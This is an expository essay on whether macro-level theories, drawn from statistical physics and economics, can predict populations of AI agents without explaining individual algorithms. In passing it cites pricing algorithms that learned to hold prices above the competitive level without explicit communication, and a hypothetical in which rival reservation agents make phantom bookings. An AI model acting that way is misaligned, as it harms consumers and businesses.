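# Whether macro-level theories can substitute for understanding individual algorithms

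## What would it mean to understand AI systems from the aggregate alone?

An aggregate, or macro-level, theory describes a population through properties of the whole, such as pressure, price or infection rate. It does not model each of the population's components, which may be molecules, people or trading programs. The gas laws relate pressure to temperature and volume without tracking each molecule. Economists draw demand curves without interviewing every buyer, and epidemiologists project outbreaks from average rates of contact and recovery.

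AI agents are a recent addition to that list. An AI agent is a program built on a learned model that acts on its own, for example by buying, posting or trading. Most current ones run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text. Engineers can record every number inside such a network but often cannot explain in human terms why it made a particular decision. If aggregate theories worked for populations of AI agents, people could predict those populations, and perhaps govern them, without first being able to explain individual agents' decisions.

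### The proposal and the objection

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, states the general principle that a few collective variables govern the large-scale behavior of a big interacting system, and that most microscopic detail is irrelevant to it. Bülbül (2026), in *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, traces the hope for such a theory to the nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte, who planned a "social physics". El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, applied the approach to AI by simulating about 10,000 small communities of language-model agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. They fitted a model adapted from the physics of magnets and concluded that the collective behavior of AI agents "follows compact and predictive dynamical laws". Itkin cautions against assuming that the principle holds for a given AI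 society without checking.

Other researchers make a weaker claim, easily confused with this one, that studying individual agents is not enough to understand the group. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that we cannot reliably infer collective behavior from individual agents and so must study it at the level of the society. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly argues that working out a model's internal mechanisms may explain a system of many agents as poorly as studying one bird explains a flock. Both may well be right, but it doesn't follow that studying the aggregate alone is enough, because some systems may require studying both the individuals and the aggregate.

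The objection is that AI components change their behavior. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that the harder a system exploits a regularity in past behavior, the faster others adapt and make that regularity obsolete. They are criticizing AI designed as though the rest of the world would not react, but the same argument applies to an aggregate law that people act on. They add that a forecast changes the situation it describes once the agents in it can anticipate the forecast. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) resist simply relabeling the humans in existing economic models as AI agents, because findings about today's AI models may not hold for the next generation and because interaction can magnify slight differences between human and AI behavior. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*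 (2026) argues that the law of large numbers often suits physical systems, but that statistical laws alone miss what matters when the components are intelligent. A post on the forum LessWrong, *models of society are built on models of agents*, applies the same concern to AI safety, arguing that averages predict well when the future population behaves like the past one.

Several researchers hold views between these two positions. The computer scientist Michael I. Jordan thinks emerging AI systems resemble markets more than chatbots and wants economics built into their design. But in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025), he concedes that the field has no equivalent of Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism from which electrical engineers derived their simplifications. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) calls for new macro-level models that draw on studies of how AI behaves.

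### Ten thousand shopping agents

A made-up market shows what is at stake. Take 10,000 AI shopping agents, each looking for one pair of headphones for one user. Every agent holds a private price limit and buys if the posted price is at or below it. Suppose the limits spread evenly from $50 to $150. At a price of $100, half the agents buy and the seller moves 5,000 pairs. At $110 the seller moves 4,000. In general, if F(p) is the share of agents whose limit lies below the price p, total demand is

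D(p) = 10,000 × (1 − F(p)).

The components here are the agents, and the aggregate quantity is total demand. Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with a few summary quantities. Here, a histogram replaces the list of who has which limit. It records how many agents have each limit, but not which ones. If two users swapped limits, total demand would stay the same. It would also stay the same whether an agent ran on the most advanced model available or on ten lines of code, provided the agent stuck to its limit. Someone has to check that condition, because the result depends heavily on it.

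*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) builds the demand curve of a fully automated consumer market in the same way, by adding up what each agent is willing to pay. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes a small laboratory version with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all LLM agents, whose private price limits run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. The resulting supply and demand curves cross at $2.00 and six trades per round. That crossing point can be calculated from the limits before any agent makes an offer, but only observing the agents can show whether they trade there.

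Agents can also misjudge what their users want. According to Hadfield and Koh, these mistakes don't distort prices if the market is large and the errors are independent and average out to zero. If ten thousand agents share a bias, say toward a particular marketplace, their errors don't average out to zero, and adding more agents with the same bias doesn't help.

### The test of closure

Calculating demand in a single week takes only arithmetic, but a theory has to predict what happens next. Suppose the seller raises the price each week by $1 for every 500 buyers above 5,000, and cuts it at the same rate when there are fewer than 5,000. If the price starts at $90, 6,000 agents buy that week, the price rises to $92, and 5,800 buy the following week.

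There are two ways to arrive at 5,800. The long way simulates each agent's decision, updates the price and counts the purchases at the end. The short way throws out the individual limits at the start and works only with the histogram and the price. A summary has closure when the two routes always agree, so that summarizing and then predicting gives the same result as simulating every component and then summarizing. Let Φ be the rule that carries the full state of the market forward one week, P the operation that summarizes a state, and Φ̂ the rule that carries the summary forward one week. Closure is then the equation

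P∘Φ = Φ̂∘P,

where the operation on the right of each ∘ comes first. Itkin uses this equation as the test of whether a cheap model can stand in for an expensive simulation, and calls the size of the gap between the two sides the commutation defect. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) states the same condition more abstractly and shows when agreement over one step extends to any finite number of steps.

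Whether the test succeeds depends on the summary as much as on the market. Suppose an analyst keeps only the average limit, $100. Every agent could have a limit of $100, or half could have a limit of $50 and half a limit of $150. At a price of $90, all 10,000 agents would buy in the first case, but only 5,000 in the second. The analyst therefore can't predict the number of buyers from the average, but could from a histogram of the limits.

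The histogram also fails to predict sales once the agents react to one another. In this example, the price stays at $100, and each agent adds $10 to its limit if the agent whose recommendations it follows bought last week. If all 5,000 non-buyers follow buyers, the 1,000 of them with limits of $90 or more now buy, and sales rise to 6,000. If the non-buyers follow only each other, sales stay at 5,000. The starting histogram is the same in both cases, so a summary that is enough to predict sales would have to include something about who follows whom.

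Itkin argues that whether averaging is legitimate depends mainly on what each agent perceives. When every agent reacts to the same population-wide number, such as an inflation rate or a global trending feed, the error of the averaged model shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of agents N grows. When agents react to their own community or their neighbors, the error levels off or grows.

Closure is usually approximate, so small errors may accumulate. Itkin gives a standard bound on the total. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε, and the summary rule multiplies any existing error by at most L from one step to the next. If L is below 1, the total error never exceeds ε/(1 − L). If L equals 1, the error can reach Tε after T steps, and if L is above 1, it can grow geometrically. The headphone seller's pricing rule has an L of 0.8, since a price that is $10 too low this week is $8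 too low the next. An error of $1 a week therefore never adds up to more than $5. With an L of 1.2, the same weekly error could reach about $187 after 20 weeks, on a product that costs around $100.

### Understanding relative to a question

Whether a summary that closes amounts to understanding depends on what somebody wants to know. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole symposium of central bankers, builds a definition around this. A question, as he defines it, specifies a quantity to determine, a set of interventions under which the answer must stay valid, and a tolerance ε within which two answers count as the same. Somebody understands a phenomenon, relative to that question, if no correct deeper account would change the answer by more than the tolerance. In symbols, a representation M suffices if

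‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε

for every correct refinement M′ of M and every intervention i in the set, where a is the answer.

This standard is generous in that it does not demand microfoundations, an account of aggregate behavior derived from the goals and constraints of individuals, at every level of detail. Brunnermeier remarks that nobody has to simulate every neuron in every human brain to understand how people behave in the aggregate. The standard is also harsh, because a single correct refinement that overturns the answer refutes a claim to understanding, and no number of refinements that leave the answer unchanged can prove one. People have learned from centuries of experience how much detail a question about humans needs, but he notes that nobody has established this yet for AI agents.

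A histogram of shopping agents' price limits is enough to predict, to within 100, how many will buy at $110 next week. But if the seller announces on Monday that the price will drop to $80 on Friday, agents that can plan ahead will wait, while agents that simply compare the price with their limit will buy. The histogram is the same for both kinds, so predicting sales after the announcement requires knowing the agents' algorithms. Economists call this general problem the Lucas critique, the argument that a relationship estimated under one policy may change when the policy does.

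"Substitute" can mean at least three things, including forecasting a system that nobody disturbs and predicting the effect of an intervention. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) formally separates these two. A summary of a system has "informational closure" if it predicts the system's spontaneous course as well as the full detail would, and "causal closure" if setting the summary quantities is enough to guarantee the outcome. The paper's example of causal closure is a computer executing the command c = a + b, where setting a and b determines c, whatever the electrons in the transistors are doing.

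The remaining job is to explain a single event or assign responsibility for it. Suppose one agent pays $400 for the $100 headphones and its user wants the money back. The fault may lie with the developer, a misleading product page or the user's own instructions. Even a demand forecast that is off by only one pair in 5,000 does not help resolve this dispute. El and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own model, which produces roughly the right mix of outcomes across communities but does not reliably place a given community in the right category. Part of that limit comes from the agents themselves, since repeated runs with the same personas, question and network often ended differently.

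### Aspirin, and components that respond

Brunnermeier offers aspirin as a case where people managed without knowing the mechanism. The drug went on sale in 1899, and doctors learned what it did from clinical observation and statistics. The pharmacologist John Vane gave a deeper account of how it works in 1971, but that account did not change how doctors prescribed it. By Brunnermeier's definition, society had understood aspirin all along for the questions that mattered. Those questions were about what happens to a patient who takes the drug, so coarse knowledge was useful for choosing interventions as well as for forecasting.

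His point depends on aspirin having stable effects and not being an agent that adapts, strategizes or fabricates evidence about itself. He adds that people had good reason to trust the scientific institutions that tested it. AI agents can break this condition in several ways, which need separate terms.

A component is adaptive if it changes its behavior in response to what happens to it. Pricing algorithms that learn by competing against each other are an example. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which such algorithms arrived at prices above the competitive level without explicit communication. An aggregate law can still hold even if components adapt. If the learning settles down, the market may have a steady price, though not the one the textbook model of competition predicts.

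A component is strategic if it chooses its actions based on how it expects others to respond. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027, when rival reservation agents make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users and the restaurants' own systems overbook to compensate. The restaurants are fully booked, but many tables are empty. Bookings had been a sound way to predict the number of diners for years, but a prediction based on them would be badly wrong that evening.

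A system is nonstationary if its statistical properties change over time. This can happen even when no agent learns or schemes, because companies replace the models their agents run on. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents in a mock online store, showing them sets of eight products in random positions. Different AI models produced very different market shares for the same products. If a provider swapped one of those models for another, demand could shift overnight even though no user's tastes or budget had changed.

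## Why can physics ignore individual molecules?

Gases are an especially favorable case for aggregate theory because their molecules don't learn, plan ahead or change the rules they follow. Physicists have spent more than 150 years working out why the theory succeeds for gases, and have found several separate reasons.

### Averaging

The pressure in a tire comes from molecules hitting the rubber. Daniel Bernoulli proposed this explanation in 1738, as Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues recount in *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024). Individual impacts vary widely, but there are so many of them that their average is nearly constant.

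Suppose each of N components contributes a random amount with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a measure of how far a contribution typically lies from the mean. If the contributions are independent, their variances (the squares of σ) add up. The total then has a mean of Nμ and a standard deviation of √N σ, so its relative fluctuation is

√N σ / Nμ = (σ/μ) / √N.

If each component's typical deviation is as large as its mean (σ/μ = 1), the total of 100 components typically fluctuates by 10%, and the total of 10,000 by 1%. A mole of gas, which fills about 25 liters at room temperature and pressure, contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules. Its relative fluctuation is 1.3 parts in a trillion, far too small for any pressure gauge to register. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick's *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Systems* derive the same 1/√N law for the energy of a gas that exchanges heat with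 its surroundings.

When there are few components, the fluctuation shrinks slowly as more are added, since cutting it by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many components. The law also requires the components to be independent, and the shopping agents were not, because they shared a bias.

### Conservation and mixing

Averaging explains why the pressure is steady, but not why we can calculate it from a few other quantities. We can do so partly because collisions change almost everything about a molecule's motion but leave some totals unchanged. In a sealed, insulated container, the energy, the volume and the number of molecules stay the same.

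Imagine that all the gas starts in the left half of a box, with every molecule moving at the same speed. The gas soon fills the box, and collisions spread the speeds into a standard pattern, the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution. Physicists call this loss of the starting arrangement mixing. An hour later, nobody could tell which half the gas started in, but nobody would need to know. For a gas of single atoms, such as helium, the pressure depends only on the energy E of the atoms' motion and the volume V:

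p = 2E / 3V.

A mole of helium in a 25-liter container exerts a pressure of about one atmosphere when its atoms have a total kinetic energy of 3,700 joules, whatever happened to the gas earlier.

Proving that mixing happens turned out to be difficult. The nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann relied on what is now called the ergodic hypothesis. In its modern form, it holds that the long-run average of any quantity in a single system equals the average over all the states its energy allows. Lucente, Baldovin and colleagues (2026), in *Khinchin's ergodicity and typicality in statistical mechanics*, explain why this assumption is too strong. It fails if any quantity besides the energy is conserved, and even where it holds, some averages could take longer than the age of the universe to converge.

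A simulation from the 1950s showed that the problem was more than a technicality. Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam, with the programmer Mary Tsingou, modeled a chain of masses joined by slightly nonlinear springs. They put all the energy into the chain's slowest pattern of vibration and expected it to spread evenly among the other patterns, but it didn't, even over long runs.

The mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin justified the theory by proving a more limited result. He considered only quantities that are sums over particles, such as energy and pressure, and only systems with very many particles. For N particles that interact negligibly, he proved that the chance of a long-run average missing its predicted value by a relative error of more than c₁N^(−1/4) is at most c₂N^(−1/4), where c₁ and c₂ are constants of order 1. For a mole of gas, the chance of an error above about one part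 in a million is therefore at most about one in a million. The physicists Peter Mazur and J. van der Linden later extended the result to particles with short-range forces.

Khinchin's proof assumes almost nothing about how the particles move. Lucente and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of masses on perfectly linear springs, which has as many conserved quantities as masses and so violates the ergodic hypothesis badly. As the chain gets longer, the velocities of a single mass still approach the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution. But the theorem covers nearly all starting states, not every one. Fermi's chain began in a very unusual state, with all its energy in one mode of vibration. For a start like that, it matters a great deal whether the system mixes and how long it takes.

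### Thermodynamics before molecules

Engineers didn't have to wait for these proofs. Sadi Carnot, James Joule, Rudolf Clausius and others built thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, out of quantities such as pressure, volume and temperature before scientists agreed that molecules existed. *Towards Macroeconomic Analysis Without Microfoundations* (Luo, MacKay and Chater, 2026) takes this history as a model for economics and points to steam tables, which list measured properties of steam that engineers use to design turbines. One of those properties is entropy, which determines what changes can happen on their own. Engineers get it from measurements because they can't compute it from first principles.

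Pierre Duhem, Ernst Mach and Wilhelm Ostwald considered atoms unnecessary, at most a convenient mathematical device, according to Baldovin and colleagues. That position collapsed in the early twentieth century, when Albert Einstein calculated how much a visible particle in a liquid should jitter if molecules were striking it, and Jean Perrin used the formula to count the molecules.

The skeptics were wrong about atoms, but their thermodynamics still held. Molecular theory added results that thermodynamics alone had not produced. James Clerk Maxwell used it to predict that a gas's viscosity, its resistance to flow, does not depend on its density, and experiments supported this. People could design a steam engine without knowing about molecules, but they needed molecular theory to understand why thin air drags on a moving object about as much as dense air does when viscosity is the main source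 of drag.

### The Ising model

Molecules in a dilute gas barely interact between collisions. The standard example of components that constantly influence one another is the Ising model, which Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising developed in the 1920s to describe magnets. El and colleagues adapted it for their communities of AI agents, replacing magnetism with opinions.

Picture a grid with a tiny magnet, or spin, at each site. Each spin s points up (+1) or down (−1). The energy of an arrangement is

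E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − h Σ sᵢ,

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbors, J is the strength of their interaction and h is an outside magnetic field. With J positive, matching neighbors lower the energy. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(−E/T), where T is the temperature in units of energy, so low-energy arrangements dominate when it is cold and matter less when it is hot.

On a square grid with no outside field, a spin whose four neighbors all point up has odds of e^(8J/T) to 1 of pointing up too. Those odds are about 2.7 to 1 at T = 8J and about 55 to 1 at T = 2J. Between these temperatures, a large grid has a critical temperature of about 2.27J. Above it, ups and downs balance over the whole grid. Below it, one direction gains a lasting majority, although the energy formula favors neither.

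Lars Onsager's exact calculation for the two-dimensional grid took until the 1940s. Physicists had long used a shortcut, mean-field theory, which replaces each spin's actual neighbors with the population average. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, derives it in two steps. A single spin in a field h has an average value of tanh(h/T), where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. If the spin has z neighbors and each one has the average value m, together they act like a field of strength zJm. With no outside field, the average must therefore satisfy

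m = tanh(βm), where β = zJ/T.

When the equation is applied repeatedly to a slight majority, m = 0.1, the result depends on β. With β = 0.5, m drops to 0.05, then 0.025, and approaches zero. With β = 1.5, it grows to 0.149, then 0.220, and settles at 0.858, meaning about 93% of the spins point the same way. The behavior switches at β = 1, so mean-field theory predicts a critical temperature of zJ.

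One short equation thus describes how a population with no built-in preference can reach near-agreement. Some of its predictions, however, are seriously wrong. On a square grid it gives a critical temperature of 4J, almost twice the correct value. At 1% below the critical temperature, it gives an average spin of 0.17, whereas the exact solution gives 0.69. For spins along a line, it wrongly predicts a lasting majority at low temperatures. Heat always breaks the alignment somewhere along the line, and the spins on either side of the break have no other way to influence each other.

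Kadanoff says the approximation is much better when each component responds to a great many others over long distances, as charged particles in a material do. This pattern fits Itkin's finding that averaging over AI agents is safest when they all react to the same population-wide number.

### Block averaging

Simple averaging also fails near the critical temperature, because patches of matching spins appear at every size, from a few sites to much of the grid, and deviations no longer cancel. Yet the most striking evidence that microscopic detail can be ignored comes from systems near this temperature.

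The argument goes back to a 1966 paper by Kadanoff, who later illustrated it in *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) with a grid of 81 spins. The method is to divide the grid into nine blocks of nine spins, replace each block with a single spin pointing the way most of its members do, and then work out what interactions among the nine new spins would reproduce the large-scale behavior of the original 81. On a bigger grid, the procedure can go on for many rounds, each giving a coarser picture of the same material.

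The new interactions are usually messier than the old ones. Even if only neighbors interacted at first, block spins may interact with more distant blocks, or in groups of four. In 1971, Kenneth Wilson dealt with this by including every interaction that the symmetries of the problem allow and following how all of them change. Close to the critical point, suitable combinations of the interactions simply grow or shrink by a constant factor in each round,

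h′ = ℓ^y h,

where h now stands for how far a combination is from its critical value, ℓ is the width of a block and y is a number specific to that combination.

With blocks three spins wide, a combination with y = 1 triples each round, so a deviation of 0.001 becomes 0.243 after five rounds. In the two-dimensional Ising model, the distance from the critical temperature behaves this way. A combination with y = −1 shrinks to a third each round, so a deviation of 1 falls to 0.004 after five rounds. Physicists call the growing combinations "relevant" and the shrinking ones "irrelevant". Materials that differ only in irrelevant combinations look the same after enough rounds.

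A magnet whose spins point along one axis and a fluid at the point where liquid and vapor become indistinguishable have little in common microscopically, but they follow the same laws near their critical points. Physicists call this universality. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022) dates the explicit hypothesis to 1971, when Kadanoff and Robert Griffiths formulated it in parallel. The shared behavior depends on a few general properties, including the number of dimensions and whether the spins can point along a line, within a plane or in any direction.

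Universality does not extend to the critical temperature. *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a graduate physics text, notes that the extra interactions created by block averaging shift this temperature, even though they fade near the critical point. Carbon dioxide reaches its critical point at 31°C and water at 374°C. Someone who knows only that both fluids belong to the Ising class can predict how the difference between liquid and vapor vanishes in each, but not at what temperature.

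### Many parameters, few that matter

Most systems aren't near a critical point, and most models outside physics don't come with a neat way to form blocks. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, looked for a more general reason why details drop out. They measured how much a model's predictions change when its parameters change, using a standard tool called the Fisher information matrix:

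g_μν = −Σₓ P(x) ∂² log P(x) / ∂θ_μ ∂θ_ν.

Here P(x) is the probability the model gives to an observation x, and the θs are its parameters. The matrix ranks combinations of parameters by how much they affect the observations. "Stiff" combinations have a large effect, while "sloppy" ones can change a lot without making a noticeable difference.

One of their test cases was a particle on a line of sites. At each tick it stays put or hops up to three sites in either direction, and seven parameters set the probabilities of these moves. After one tick, all seven matter equally, because the positions of many such particles reveal each probability directly. After several ticks, some features matter much more than others. The most important is whether the total number of particles is growing (the model allows this), followed by whether they drift to one side and how fast they spread out, while the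 finer details of the hopping matter less and less.

A made-up comparison shows why. Under one rule, a particle has an equal chance of each of seven moves: staying put, or moving one, two or three sites left or right. Under another, it never moves two sites, and the other five moves are equally likely. After one tick, the rules are easy to tell apart because only the first can put particles two sites from the start. After 100 ticks, the particles have spread to a standard deviation of 20 sites under both rules, and the two distributions are almost identical in shape.

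Machta and colleagues found the same pattern in an Ising model with 13 parameters. As they observed fewer of the sites, only the external field and the distance from the critical temperature stayed important. Models from systems biology and neural networks had similar rankings of parameter combinations by importance. In some of these models, measuring the sloppiest combination shown would take about ten billion times as much data as measuring the stiffest.

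*Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes this "parameter-space compression" from "state-space compression", such as describing the shopping agents' price limits with a histogram. Parameter-space compression is more directly relevant to algorithms because it suggests that two populations built differently could behave alike.

But whether a parameter is sloppy depends on the question. Machta and colleagues found no steep ranking of parameters in the hopping or Ising model when they observed every microscopic detail, and they expect none in experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time. Predicting a particle's next hop, for example, requires all seven parameters of the hopping model.

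### What does irrelevance explain?

*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) gives the best-known argument that large systems need their own concepts. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from them. Physicists knew all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, about 30 years before they explained it.

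One of his examples was the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at its tip. It turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, so on average it spends equal time in each orientation. Phosphorus trifluoride has the same shape but heavier atoms, and nobody had observed it flipping at a measurable rate. Some large crystals also have two equivalent states, but they would not flip between them on their own in the lifetime of the universe. Such a crystal is therefore asymmetrical, even though the laws governing it and the two molecules are symmetrical.

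*On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) argues that Anderson explicitly accepted reductionism, although readers have often taken him to mean that large-scale behavior doesn't follow from the parts at all. In *Less is Different* (2011), the philosopher Butterfield argues that emergence and reduction are compatible. He defines emergence as behavior that is new and robust compared with that of the parts, and reduction as deducing one theory from another. A system can have both, because physicists can often deduce the new behavior by letting the number of parts go to infinity.

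In a finite Ising model, the averages always change smoothly with temperature, so a perfectly sharp transition requires an infinite grid, but real objects are finite. According to Kadanoff, physicists at a 1937 meeting disagreed so much about whether the theory could explain sharp transitions that the chairman put the question to a vote. Butterfield argues that a weaker version of the new behavior already appears in large finite systems, and that this version is the physically real one.

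In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) ask how a crude model can explain anything. One of their examples is a simulated fluid made of particles hopping around a hexagonal grid. No real fluid looks like this, but the simulation reproduces the way fluid in a pipe flows fastest in the middle. Batterman and Rice argue that the model is explanatory because methods like block averaging show that its differences from the real fluid don't matter, not because it resembles the fluid.

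Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that if a model explains a real fluid because both belong to the same class, then the fluid equally explains the model. Belonging to the class also seems to him to be the kind of shared feature that Batterman and Rice call insufficient. He denies that an explanation citing a shared feature must include why so many systems have it. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defense of Batterman and Rice's account, replies that they want to explain a pattern across many different systems, not the behavior of one fluid.

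That defense persuasively explains what Batterman and Rice were trying to do, but it makes their standard harder to meet. Someone has to show that the differences are irrelevant, which in physics usually starts with a model of the parts and how they interact. Physicists can ignore a great deal about molecules partly because they studied them. In thermodynamics, they took the other route, measuring the aggregate carefully and repeatedly checking that the laws held.

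### Glass

Neither route works well for some materials. When a liquid cools fast enough, its molecules can get stuck before they form a crystal, producing a glass. Kadanoff describes such a system as moving through a small set of its possible arrangements. The set grows very slowly and never includes most of them.

Two pieces of glass with the same composition, temperature and pressure can have different densities because one cooled faster than the other. The usual summary quantities therefore lack closure, and predicting how the glass will behave also requires some of its history. Lucente and colleagues note that in glassy systems the result may depend on how one defines an average over time.

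Anderson listed glasses among the open questions in 1972, and Kadanoff wrote in 2009 that physicists still did not understand them. Physicists have made progress, including Giorgio Parisi's methods for disordered systems, which Baldovin and colleagues count among the field's main recent achievements. Molecules in a glass don't learn or anticipate anything, so an aggregate theory can run into trouble even when the parts have no intelligence.

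### What physics assumes about the parts

The successes described here rest on assumptions that anyone borrowing the methods would need to check:

- The parts are numerous. In a market of 22 traders, independent deviations as large as the mean would still leave the total fluctuating by about 21%.
- They depend on one another only weakly. Block averaging can handle strong correlations near a critical point, but the standard argument relies on interactions that are short-range and the same throughout the material.
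- Their rules are fixed. Steam tables remain useful because water molecules follow the same laws every year.
- They are indifferent to the theory. Publishing a steam table doesn't change the steam, but publishing a price forecast can change the price.

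## How does economics explain markets without modeling each mind?

A few numbers can describe a gas molecule, but not a shopper. Luo and colleagues note that each participant in an economy is roughly as complex as a human brain, and that making the psychology in a theory even modestly more realistic quickly makes the theory too hard to solve. Economists have often avoided the problem by studying what people are able to do and ignoring how they choose.

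### Random buyers

In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Gary Becker asked what would happen to demand if buyers had no sense at all. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, turned his argument into an exercise that students can run in a spreadsheet. Each buyer has an income I of 100 to spend on two goods, X and Y. A unit of Y costs 1 and a unit of X costs p. Every buyer spends a random share of income on X, with all shares from 0 to 100% equally likely, and the rest on Y. The average share is one half, so average purchases of X are

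x̄ = I / 2p.

Buyers take an average of 50 units of X at a price of 1, 25 at a price of 2, and 12.5 at a price of 4. This is an ordinary downward-sloping demand curve, even though none of these buyers has any preferences.

Individual buyers often violate the law of demand. If the price of X falls from 2 to 1 and everyone draws a new random share of their budget to spend on it, one buyer in four will end up with less X. In Peck's simulation, 4 of the 14 buyers he lists did so. Average purchases across his 43 buyers still fell as the price rose, from 42.6 units each at a price of 1 to 22.7 at 2 and 14.5 at 4.

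Random buyers purchase less of a good on average when its price rises, and not only because the higher price makes them poorer. Economists test this by giving buyers enough extra money to afford their old basket. The average basket was 25 units of X and 50 of Y, which costs 150 once the price of X rises from 2 to 4. With 150 to spend, random buyers take an average of 150/8 = 18.75 units of X, which is still less than 25. The effect may not appear in a small group. When Peck simulated ten buyers, average purchases rose as the price doubled, but with 50 buyers they fell.

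Becker also considered buyers at the other extreme, who stick to their old basket whenever they can, as Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013) explain in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*. In the same example, those who had bought up to 25 units of X can still afford their basket with an income of 150, so they change nothing. The others had bought between 25 and 50 units, averaging 37.5, and can no longer afford their basket. At the new price, 150 buys at most 37.5 units of X, so this group's average has to fall unless every one of them gives up Y entirely.

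The argument's one assumption about behavior is that the average share of income spent on X doesn't depend on its price. Suppose the price went up from 2 to 2.40 and buyers took this as a sign of a coming shortage. If they raised the average share from 50% to 70%, purchases would rise from 25 units to about 29.

Becker meant to defend conventional economics by showing that its predictions hold even if people are irrational. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), a blog post, draws a conclusion less favorable to it from the same argument. If budgets alone can produce the demand curve, the curve isn't evidence that people maximize anything, and a society with different institutions might need a different economics. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer add that economists who drop rationality must also drop the claim that markets give people what they want, because a random buyer doesn't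 want any particular basket. Both points seem right, since Becker's result supports a prediction about quantities but leaves open whether anyone benefits.

It also doesn't explain where the prices come from. The economist Israel Kirzner argued in 1962 that buyers who never revise their plans can't push a price toward the level at which supply meets demand.

### Zero-intelligence traders

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested something close to Kirzner's point in 1993 by letting random traders set the prices. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the design. Six buyers and six sellers traded units of an unnamed good. Each buyer had a private value for each unit, and each seller had a private cost. They met in a continuous double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and a trade takes place as soon as a bid and an offer cross. Each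 trade cancelled all the other standing bids and offers.

Gode and Sunder ran this market with graduate business students and with two kinds of program. The "unconstrained" programs offered random whole-number prices from 1 to 200. The "constrained" programs did the same but never offered a price at which they would lose money. Neither kind had memory or learned anything, so Gode and Sunder called them zero-intelligence traders.

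They measured the result by allocative efficiency, the share of the maximum possible gains from trade that a market achieves. If a buyer values a unit at $100 and a seller can supply it for $40, their trade creates a gain of $60, whatever price they agree on. Across five different sets of values and costs, the students and the constrained programs both came close to 99%. The unconstrained programs did no better than about 90%, and their prices did not converge.

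*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes a comparison from Sunder's classroom in which theory predicted a price of $82 to $86. When students traded by keyboard, prices settled in the low eighties. The students also wrote trading programs, which differed widely from one another and from how the students themselves traded. Prices in the programs' market started near $100 and then settled in the predicted range. Twelve copies of a one-line random program produced more erratic prices, but these also ended up close to that range. Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain this result and found none that mattered.

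Much of the explanation is who trades first. Buyers with high values make high bids more often than other buyers, and sellers with low costs make low offers more often than other sellers. These traders tend to trade with each other early and leave the market. The remaining traders can only agree on prices within a narrower range, close to where supply and demand cross.

A simpler auction shows how much the rules contribute. Suppose one item goes to the highest bidder. One buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd of others each value it at β, which is less than 1. Everyone bids a random amount up to their own value, so somebody in the crowd will bid almost exactly β. The first buyer outbids the crowd with probability 1 − β. Otherwise the item goes to somebody who values it at only β. The expected efficiency is therefore

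(1 − β) × 1 + β × β = 1 − β(1 − β).

Efficiency is 91% when β is 0.1, because the item rarely goes to the wrong buyer. It is also 91% when β is 0.9, because although the item usually goes to the wrong buyer, little value is lost when it does. Efficiency is lowest, at 75%, when β is 0.5. Sunder reports the same lower bound for a market with only binding contracts and priority for the best price. Letting sellers make offers as well raises the bound to 81%.

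So the 99% figure depends on the market's setup. In Sunder's model, random traders' efficiency ranges from about 80% to 100%, depending on the values and costs of the people who ought not to trade. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the original experiment and found that its result relies heavily on a previously unnoticed detail of the auction's rules.

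Random traders reach efficient outcomes more reliably than they reach equilibrium prices. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, the average price among random traders can be far from the equilibrium price, by an amount that probability theory predicts. In a hypothetical market, ten sellers each have one unit that costs them $50, and five buyers each want one unit and would pay up to $100. Competition among the sellers should drive the price down to $50, but random traders strike deals anywhere between $50 and $100 because no seller notices that undercutting would win a customer. The market can still be fully efficient, since every trade creates a total gain of $50 at any of these prices, but the buyers get less of that gain than they would at the equilibrium price.

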